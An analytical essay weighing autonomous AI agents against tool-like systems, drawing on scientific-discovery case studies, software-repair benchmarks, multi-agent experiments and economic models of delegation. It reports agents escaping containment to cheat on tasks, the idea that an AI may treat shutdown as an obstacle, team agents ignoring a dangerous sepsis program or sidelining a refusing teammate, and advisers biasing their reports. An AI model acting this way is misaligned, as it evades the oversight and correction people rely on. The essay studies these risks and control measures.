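Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes an argument that bears directly on that missing scaffold. He claims that being able to finish long, difficult projects and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same thing. Long projects keep going wrong in unforeseen ways, so a system that completes them must keep finding its way back to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which makes no claim about feelings. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

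Soares adds that the AI's target may not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and later invented birth control. An AI that is good at getting past obstacles may treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

Readers disagreed. One predicted that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without goals that carry over from one situation to another. He expected most of the agency to come from the scaffold, which would tell the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and review the result. Another compared language models to a calculator, which is still a tool when someone builds it into a machine that pursues a goal, even though the machine as a whole is not. A third thought the dispute couldn't be settled yet because nobody knows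 how to measure how tool-like a system is.

Events since then fit Soares's claim, at least for the kind of agents companies now build. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them. He attributes this to their training, first on text by people who were pursuing goals and then by trial and error. Such training, he writes, makes a system behave as if it were pursuing whatever was rewarded. He thinks a different kind of training would avoid the problem, but nobody has trained a frontier model that way, so these incidents can't show whether he is right.

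Soares and Bengio disagree less than they seem to. Soares defines wanting by what the whole system does, so a predictor and a scaffold that together got a project past every obstacle would count as wanting to finish it. Bengio's design would put that persistence into code that people can read and limit. But readable code may not be persistent enough. The halving rule, for example, doesn't cover a broken incubator. A scaffold could query the Predictor for what a resourceful scientist would do, and then do it. But if it handles every obstacle this way, the code is only a short loop, and people can learn very little from reading it about what the system will do next.

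### Tools and proposers

Some of the most useful scientific AI has no persistence and doesn't choose what to do next. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and AI weather models predict the coming days from current conditions. Both had excellent records to learn from, since biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and weather stations collect data whether or not anyone has a hypothesis. Few scientific questions come with such good data. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) notes that researchers value AlphaFold partly because it reports how confident it is in each part of a prediction, so they know when to use another method.

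Google's Co-Scientist works on more open questions. Its subagents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google calls it an agent, but it gives the scientist a list of proposals, so by the usual test it is a tool, though one that works with a lot of autonomy internally. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés asked it how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, a problem his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade on. Within two days it returned five explanations. The first was the team's own unpublished answer, that the bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

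Gary Peltz at Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's helped. This evidence is encouraging but thin. If two of the five drugs work, chance alone would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Google also had an incentive to publicize its best results.

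In both cases the AI acted autonomously only in searching through ideas, which affects nothing outside the computer. People supplied the question and did the experiments. Asking Penadés to approve each subagent's criticism of another would have slowed the work without making anyone safer.

People give Google's AlphaEvolve a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. It generates many candidates, keeps the best, and produces new ones from those, all without supervision. It has helped design Google's chips and helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems. Its loop is almost as rigid as the biologist's halving rule. A bounded system can therefore make discoveries while running unattended for days, as long as software can score the results. In materials science, somebody still has to make and measure the best candidates to confirm them.

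Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, while people did little beyond writing the first prompt. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, 354 of 1,320 designs worked, or 27%. On one target, a Claude model succeeded with 40% of its designs, compared with 3.7% for the human entrants in a competition. On another, none of 90 designs worked. Anthropic expects that expert protein designers would get better results by guiding Claude and commenting on intermediate results, but it didn't test this.

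### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Writing it in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, took another 17 hours.

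No person could have approved each step. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, so about 85 people would have had to read day and night to keep up.

But Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. According to OpenAI's own account, staff chose the problems and assigned some groups of agents to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in some 50 hours, staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that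 found the proof had received this kind of help. OpenAI didn't run the same agents without it, so nobody knows how much difference it made.

These decisions about direction also determined where a lot of money went. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the output for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

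People may also have supplied the most valuable hint. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked on related problems for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex. They had solved a version without viscosity, in which an outside force pushes the fluid, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did so first. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work, but it can't rule out that data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Willison suggests that knowing a solution exists might now be enough to prompt a search costing millions.

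Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it answers the question mathematicians cared about. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, for example, allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

The agents were autonomous but bounded. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them. These limits barely reduce performance in mathematics, because a proof needs nothing from outside. But the arrangement's safety depends on the isolation, and the agents in Bengio's account had escaped theirs.

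### An odd pattern in viral DNA

Later in September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. The system comes with a row of repeated DNA sequences, much like CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them spotted the repeats by eye.

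Among the discoveries of 2026, this is the best case for Gwern's view. A program can scan for repeats if somebody tells it to, but these agents were looking for anything strange, and nobody could have specified beforehand what that would be. Still, the agents used their freedom only to read databases and run analyses, and people then did the laboratory work.

There is a dispute about how free the search was. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said that it doesn't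 train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. If Mestre is right, the example is weaker evidence of what agents can discover without people.

Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and more agents can't find out by reasoning alone. Google DeepMind's researchers call this problem the validation bottleneck. AI has made ideas easy to generate, but testing them is as slow as ever because cells take time to grow. In such fields, a tool that proposes good experiments is nearly as useful as an agent, because human review takes little time compared with testing, like a day's review in a two-year drug trial. Agents have the largest advantage where software can check the result within hours, as in mathematics, programming and much of AI research. Automated laboratories could add parts of biology to that group, but they are expensive, suit only some fields, and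 are still at an early stage.

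## Can systems built from separate bounded parts keep up?

AlphaEvolve and the planned Scientist AI scaffold both split research between a model and ordinary code. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed organising all advanced AI similarly, as a large collection of services that each do a limited task, such as translating a text or testing a program. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

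### Drexler's economic argument

Customers pay for AI to do particular jobs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every ability an AI could have. New jobs will need new services, so a collection of AI services must include some that develop others. Drexler reasons that such a collection could do anything a general, self-improving agent could do, and that companies and armies would have no compelling practical reason to build such an agent. He also expects services to be easier to build than the agent, because engineers can test each part separately, reuse the good ones and have competing versions check each other.

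Some of the services can be agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. Drexler's example is the self-driving car. A manufacturer that pools the experience of N cars gathers experience N times as fast as one car would, and can spread the cost of training over all N.

Drexler claims that this approach sacrifices neither generality nor efficiency. The claim about generality is true almost by definition, because he counts coordinating the services as one more service. Whether the approach is efficient is an empirical question, since somebody or something has to split up each job, pass information between the parts and combine the results. Drexler acknowledges critics who expect high development costs. By contrast, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the best general models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will send each task to the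 cheapest specialist that is good enough.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave what has become the standard argument against hand-designed structure. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. But computing kept getting cheaper, and simpler methods that could use more of it eventually won. In chess, for example, programs that searched very deeply beat programs that relied on human ideas about the game. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computing.

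A pipeline of separate parts reflects a human idea about how to divide the work, so the lesson suggests that a general model trained on the whole job will overtake it. This happened in machine translation, where engineers used to combine a table of phrase translations with separate models of word order and fluent text. In 2016, Google began replacing its pipeline with a single neural network trained on whole sentences.

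But Google Translate stayed a tool that takes in text and returns text. Drexler uses translation as an example of a safe service that could become superhuman. Sutton's lesson is about how a program finds its answers, and it doesn't imply that the program should be free to act on them.

Driving is a less clear case. A modular system has separate parts that recognise objects, predict their movements and plan a path, while an end-to-end system learns to drive directly from camera images. Tesla moved most of its driver-assistance software to end-to-end learning in 2024. By then Waymo's more modular system had been carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel for several years, while Tesla's customers still had to watch the road. However, Waymo also used laser sensors and detailed maps and served only a few cities, so its lead doesn't show that modular systems drive better. By late 2025 Waymo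 was also training its parts together, but it kept readable outputs between them, such as lists of nearby objects, so that other software could check those outputs.

### A pipeline against agents in software repair

Software repair provides better evidence because researchers have tested pipelines and agents on the same bugs. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. A repair counts as correct if the code then passes a set of tests.

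In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether fixing software bugs requires agents, which most researchers were building for the job at the time. Their pipeline runs in a set order, and the model never decides what to do next. The model names the files most likely to contain the bug and narrows them down to particular functions and lines. It then writes 40 possible repairs, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug. Ordinary code runs the tests, discards the repairs that do worst, and submits the most common of those that remain.

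Agentless, running on GPT-4o, fixed 96 of 300 bugs (32%) at an average cost of $0.70 per bug. SWE-agent, an agent running on the same model, fixed 18% at $2.53 per bug. No open-source agent fixed more bugs than Agentless, though the best closed commercial system fixed 43%. Xia and colleagues thought agents did poorly because the models of the time misused their tools, got lost over 30 or 40 steps and seldom recovered from a mistake. Better models could overcome these weaknesses.

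Systems built from separate bounded parts have largely kept up. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran Agentless and several agents on 100 bugs, using three small models that a company could run on its own hardware. The table compares Agentless with the best agent for each model. Token counts include failed attempts.

| | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
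| Bugs fixed by Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| Bugs fixed by the best agent | 63 | 51 | 54 |
| Tokens per fixed bug, Agentless | 0.1 million | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |
| Tokens per fixed bug, best agent | 15.6 million | 6.9 million | 4.3 million |

This version of Agentless wrote only one repair per bug and ran no tests of its own, which weakens the apparent evidence that the bitter lesson came true here after two years. Writing more repairs and testing them can matter a great deal. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for a similar pipeline and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people had checked. The pipeline fixed 48.0% of them with one repair and one test per bug, and 60.4% with 40 of each. Generating many repairs and testing them is a form of search, so a fixed pipeline can also benefit from more computing power.

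Agentless could make more than 150 attempts with the tokens that the best agent for Qwen3-Coder-Next used on one bug, according to figures from Zhao and colleagues. But extra attempts help only if the tests distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones. In the 2024 study, Agentless wrote tests that reproduced 213 of the 300 bugs, and the developers' correct repairs passed only 94 of those tests.

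Better models also make agents less wasteful. Zhao and colleagues estimate that an agent using GPT-5 fixed 70 of the same 100 bugs, with about 1 million tokens per fix. Most of the small-model combinations used more tokens than that and fixed fewer bugs. This weakens the case for cheap specialists, though tokens from a small model usually cost less.

We shouldn't read too much into the absolute scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the answers in training. The Chinese edition, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), adds that OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct repairs. Comparing two designs that use the same model is safer,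 since both benefit from anything the model has memorised.

The most durable part of the pipeline is probably the checker. It contains human knowledge about what counts as a right answer but leaves the model free to find that answer however it can. This combination produced the Navier–Stokes proof, where thousands of agents searched and Lean checked the result.

### When several agents beat one

Drexler's services would have to work together, and researchers have begun to measure how this coordination affects performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on the same computing budget, using nine models and six benchmarks. The ranges below show performance relative to the single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

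| Task | Change in success with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −70% to −39% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily into separate parts. One agent can read the news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator puts the findings together. But in the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and one to do the crafting. Messages between the agents used up computing they needed for planning.

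Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This counts against designs made of many parts, because better models will push more tasks past that point. But the threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on new data, and the software and command-line results came from 20 tasks each.

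Part of the problem is that each agent sees only what the others pass on. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything one agent can read, and M the message it writes for the next agent. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. On questions that require combining several facts, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent matched or beat teams when both could use the same number of tokens for thinking.

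The inequality holds no matter how well an agent reads, but the case for a single agent also assumes that it makes full use of everything it is given. Real models can lose track of long material, and then a team whose members each read less may do better. A team can also do better by using more computing in total, which may be worthwhile when the answer is valuable or urgent.

### Who divides the work

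In their study, Kim and colleagues chose each team's structure in advance. A model that divides its own work could split up the financial report and leave the stone wall to one agent. It could also learn from experience which divisions work, which is the kind of learning Sutton recommends. The bitter lesson therefore counts mainly against divisions that people design and keep after the models no longer need them.

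Dividing a task into separate skills can still help in training, because the model can later use those skills without the pipeline. Yang and colleagues first taught their model to find bugs, repair them and write tests as separate skills. They then trained it further on about 5,000 recorded agent runs and let it choose its own steps. In a single attempt, the agent fixed 48.6% of the bugs, almost the same as the pipeline with one repair and one test.

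Letting the model divide the work has a drawback for safety, though, because people can't test each part in advance if they don't know what the parts will be. Such testing was much of the appeal of Drexler's services. But people can still decide which files the agents may open, how much they may spend and which actions need approval. These limits don't specify how to solve a problem, so Sutton's argument gives little reason to think they will hold a model back more as computing gets cheaper.

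### Does division make AI safer?

Recent experiments cast doubt on our assumption that dividing the work is safer. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 business tasks. Ten were consulting jobs based on real cases in which American regulators had punished companies. The teams' work was better for business but less ethical. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points higher excluding cases where an agent refused the job. When one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

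Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000, but no program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else already costs an average of $1,445.

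The study compared a single agent doing a whole job with a team in which a manager agent split the job among eight programmer agents. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from its model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

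The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Each programmer agent kept to its own module. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient data, so they noticed fewer dangerous results. When they did notice one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. On average across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. That gap fell to 4 points when the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence but not proof, because another AI model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

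Srinivasan and colleagues found that a group chat and several kinds of review, including safety-focused reviews, didn't work reliably. The best results came when the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe and also made one programmer responsible for the result, with permission to change any file. Together these measures raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 points compared with an ordinary team. They were less successful in the news task with Opus 4.6, where the team remained 8 points behind a single agent. The study covered only Claude models.

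The safety lead worked by partly undoing the division, because one agent could again see and change everything. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get safety from narrow parts alone. A person might be able to do the same job by testing the finished program and sending it back, without giving any agent that much access, but the study didn't try this.

Drexler warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, and called for more research on how to prevent this. Tomašev and colleagues add that a network of limited agents could acquire general abilities without anyone noticing at first, and that it would be hard to establish who was responsible for any harm. They suggest keeping such networks away from the open internet and having people check outputs before they affect the outside world.

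Narrow parts protect against some dangers. A translation service with no access to a bank account can't empty it, however capable the service becomes. But in the sepsis task, agents that stayed within their assigned modules still produced a dangerous program together.

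## What does the economics of delegation say about AI autonomy?

A manager who knows less than her subordinate can ask for advice and then decide, or she can let the subordinate decide. An AI tool is like the adviser, and an autonomous agent is like the subordinate who decides. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, and their standard result favours the agent. The manager usually does better to let the subordinate decide when their aims differ only slightly, even if asking for advice takes no time.

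### Why advice loses information

Suppose the online shop has to set its advertising budget each week. The owner knows only that the right amount is somewhere between $0 and $10,000. An AI that has analysed the sales data can work out the exact amount, but its developer trained it to raise sales rather than profit, so it always favours spending $1,000 too much.

Economists put this kind of problem on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount x is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the AI's bias b is 0.1, and spending an amount a causes a loss of (a − x)². Squaring makes one large mistake worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. If the owner ignores the AI, her best choice is the midpoint, $5,000, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

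If the owner asks the AI for a figure and believes it, the AI does best by naming one that is $1,000 too high. If she expects this and subtracts $1,000, the AI does best by adding $2,000, and so on, so she can't rely on any exact figure. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that an adviser in this position ends up revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

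Here there are two ranges, below and above $3,000. The owner spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is $1,500 if the AI reports "low" and $6,500 if it reports "high". The boundary has to be at $3,000 because at that point the AI favours $4,000, which is equally far from $1,500 and $6,500. Below $3,000 the AI prefers the low budget, and above $3,000 it prefers the high one, so it has no reason to misreport. The owner's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

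If she lets the AI spend the money itself, it overspends by $1,000 every week. Her loss is b², or 0.010, a third of the loss with advice. The loss is smaller because the AI's spending reflects all its information, and a small, constant error does less damage than vague advice.

### What a limit adds

The owner can do better still by setting a maximum budget. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, which was written with financial advisers in mind, shows that the best maximum is 1 − b, or $9,000 for the shop. The AI reaches that limit whenever the right amount is above $8,000. In those weeks the right amount averages $9,000, so the owner would choose the same budget herself if she knew only that the right amount was above $8,000. Her loss falls to b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0087. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no binding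 rule for turning the AI's report into a budget does better, even one that uses chance.

The average losses for other biases are:

| Bias b | Ignoring the AI | Advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
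| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

With n ranges, the loss from advice is

1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3

Ottaviani's draft leaves out the square in the first term of the expected loss from advice, which makes advice look worse than it is. With two or more ranges, the correct loss is always more than b², the loss from full delegation, so full delegation beats any informative advice. Once b reaches 0.25, the AI can't credibly report anything, but full delegation still beats ignoring the AI until b reaches 1/(2√3), or about 0.29.

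Small misalignment favours delegation over advice, which loses about 33 times as much at a bias of 0.01. Limiting the agent matters more as misalignment grows. The limit reduces the loss by only 13% at a bias of 0.1. At 0.3, an unlimited agent does worse than ignoring the AI, but a bounded agent loses about a third less than ignoring it would. The bounded agent does better than both the adviser and the unlimited agent at every bias up to 0.5.

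The bias matters only relative to the owner's uncertainty. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found more generally that a manager should delegate as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with her own uncertainty. If the shop's owner already knew that the right budget lay within a $3,000 range, she would lose only 0.0075 by choosing the middle of that range, and the AI with a bias of 0.1 would do worse. The case for agents therefore gets stronger as AI comes to know more than its users, even if its alignment doesn't improve.

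Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the manager worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This weakens the case for designs with a human in the loop. A subordinate who expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever the manager will approve, which may not be the best option for either of them.

Not every model favours delegation. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision himself learns only what he needs for his own purposes, but one who has to persuade someone else may do better to gather information that is equally useful to them both. In those cases, asking the expert for advice works better than delegating the decision to him. An AI that chooses its own searches might behave similarly, but only if it takes account of how people will receive its advice.

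### Advisers with no agenda

All these results about advice assume an adviser that chooses its words for their effect. Karnofsky's tool and Bengio's predictor wouldn't do this. If the right budget were $7,200, they would report $7,200, and the owner's loss would be zero, lower than for any other option in the table. The only drawback would be the time she spends reading and acting on the report. The economic argument that agents make better decisions than tools therefore applies only to tools that have something like a goal of their own.

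Today's chatbots are probably somewhere in between, because developers train them partly on people's ratings. But a chatbot doesn't have to rely on the owner's trust. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the sender can say anything, true or not. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, that verifiable information needs a different kind of model. If the chatbot attaches the sales figures and a calculation that the owner can check, it has much less room to exaggerate.

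Many users won't check, though. Ottaviani observes that someone who follows every recommendation in effect delegates the decision. Such people can also change the advice. Suppose half the shop owners take the AI's figure literally, the other half see through it, and the AI can't tell them apart. In Ottaviani's model, the AI then names a figure that is b/(1 − p) too high, where p is the share of owners who see through it. With a bias of 0.1, that is $2,000 too much. Owners who see through the figure subtract $2,000 and lose nothing, while those who take it literally lose 0.04, four times what they would have lost by giving the AI their money outright.

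Training could inflate the figures in the same way, without any chatbot working this out, if a developer rewards whatever wording leads the average user to the outcome the training favours.

### Formal and real authority

A sensible manager, not just a gullible one, can end up approving everything a subordinate proposes. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows too little to pick something better, and the subordinate's aims are close enough to hers, her best choice is to approve the proposal, which leaves the subordinate with real authority.

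In their model, B is the manager's profit from her favourite project, and α is the share of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. She learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Leaving out the cost of learning, her expected profit is

- E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B if she keeps the right to decide
- e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B if she gives it away

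The difference is E × e × (1 − α) × B, so formal authority matters only when the principal and the agent are both informed and disagree.

Suppose a person supervising an AI agent can judge 10% of its decisions for herself, the agent is informed about 90% of them, and its favourite option is worth 80% as much to her as her own. Her right to decide is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 1.8% of the best possible profit, before she counts her time. If she takes on more agents and can judge only 1% of their decisions, that right is worth 0.18%. She keeps the formal right to decide, but the outcome is almost the same as if she didn't have it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and someone who supervises many fast agents faces a lot of both.

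This calculation leaves out disasters, because it assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never makes the manager worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole discuss in footnotes what changes if some projects are harmful. If the manager knows in advance which option is harmful and tempting, she should rule it out. If she will learn this only later, she should keep a veto for that case. Even a manager who can't judge a proposal can refuse to approve it until the subordinate shows that it isn't harmful. A company could refuse to let an agent change its customer database until the agent has produced a working backup. The person who approves the change would need to understand only the backup.

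They also describe an arrangement much like a human on the loop, in which the manager can stop the subordinate's work but loses something by doing so. She will step in only if the damage from carrying on is greater than that loss. This "contingent delegation" keeps much of the subordinate's initiative and some of the manager's control, but it depends on the manager noticing the problem while she can still reverse it.

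One of the main reasons economists give for delegating doesn't carry over to AI. People work harder to understand a problem if nobody can overrule them, so a manager can get more effort from a subordinate by giving up control. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, even find cases where a manager prefers a slightly biased subordinate to an unbiased one, because she loses less by restricting the biased subordinate's choices to make ignorance unattractive. An AI agent's effort depends mostly on its training and on how much computing its deployer pays for, so it needs no such encouragement, but the person delegating to it still does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager who delegates also puts less effort into informing herself, which makes it harder for her to take the decision back later.

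### Who gains from autonomous AI

These models describe one manager and one subordinate. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) ask how AI autonomy affects output and wages across a whole economy.

In their model, people have equal time but different amounts of knowledge. Jobs involve problems of varying difficulty, and a person can finish a job only by solving its problem or getting help from someone who can. Less knowledgeable people become workers, and more knowledgeable people help them with the hard problems. Computing power is abundant compared with human time, and AI turns it into any number of identical assistants with a fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can do jobs itself or help people with theirs, while non-autonomous AI can only help.

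Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because non-autonomous AI can contribute only to jobs that a person has started. Once everyone has the help they can use, the remaining computing power is idle.

The least knowledgeable people, however, earn the most when AI isn't autonomous. Suppose a finished job pays $100 and takes an hour, the AI can solve 85% of the problems, and a beginner can solve none. If the AI can only help people, spare computing power has no other use, so help is free and the beginner earns an average of $85 an hour. If the AI can also work alone, an hour of its time could earn $85 elsewhere, so an hour of help costs $85. A beginner who needs half an hour of help per job then pays $42.50 and keeps $42.50. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI because it does routine work for them, whereas non-autonomous AI may compete with them as an adviser.

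Ide and Talamàs think this could explain why studies of AI's effect on work seem to conflict. In a customer-support centre, an AI assistant helped less skilled staff a lot and experienced staff very little, as their model predicts for an AI that only advises. But after ChatGPT came out, job advertisements for entry-level office work fell while those for executives rose, which fits an AI that does the work itself. The hiring data is weaker evidence, since other things also affected hiring in those years.

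Ide and Talamàs's result about output resembles Gwern's proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. In their model, autonomous AI never does anything harmful, so allowing more uses can only help. They show that a rule against autonomy would reduce output, but they don't estimate by how much in a real economy or compare the loss with the damage the rule might prevent. Their results on wages suggest that less skilled workers would have a financial reason to favour such a rule, while experts and owners of computing power would have one to oppose it.

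### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Employers can manage subordinates whose aims differ from theirs by paying for good results, watching the work, and punishing or dismissing those who abuse their position. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that all of these methods may fail with AI agents. A bonus may not change how an agent pursues its goal, supervisors may be unable to follow work that is very fast or hard to interpret, and it isn't clear how anyone would fine or shame software. Kolt still finds the comparison useful for identifying problems, such as how much discretion an instruction gives. For example, an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website has to work out which ways of making money its user would accept.

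Some legal scholars had already rejected the comparison. Kolt reports that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Simon Chesterman, a law professor, argued that agency law helps least where AI is fastest, most autonomous and hardest to understand, because that law presumes that the AI itself bears some responsibility. Other scholars replied that the law has always dealt with agents who use their own judgment and depart from instructions. Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law may get stronger as AI becomes more autonomous, but uses agency law only to analyse the problem.

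The models of advice and delegation rely little on pay and punishment, so the failure of those incentives with AI weakens the models less than it might seem to. The shop owner never pays the AI for good results, and Aghion and Tirole assume for most of their paper that the subordinate doesn't respond to money. The manager can only control what the subordinate may do, and that works at least as well on software as on people. A payment system can enforce a $9,000 limit exactly. Developers can also test an AI in thousands of invented situations before anyone relies on it, which no employer can do with a job applicant.

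A more serious problem is that nobody knows the AI's bias, b. Ottaviani notes that the manager has to know the subordinate's objective to set the best limit. An employer can learn an employee's habits over the years, but an AI's behaviour can change with a new version or an unfamiliar task. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of a bias of only 0.02 and a 10% chance of a bias of 1, which would make it overspend by $10,000 every week. Its average bias is 0.118, well below 0.29. But the expected loss from full delegation is 0.100, which is worse than ignoring the AI, and almost all of that loss comes from the 10% chance of a large bias.

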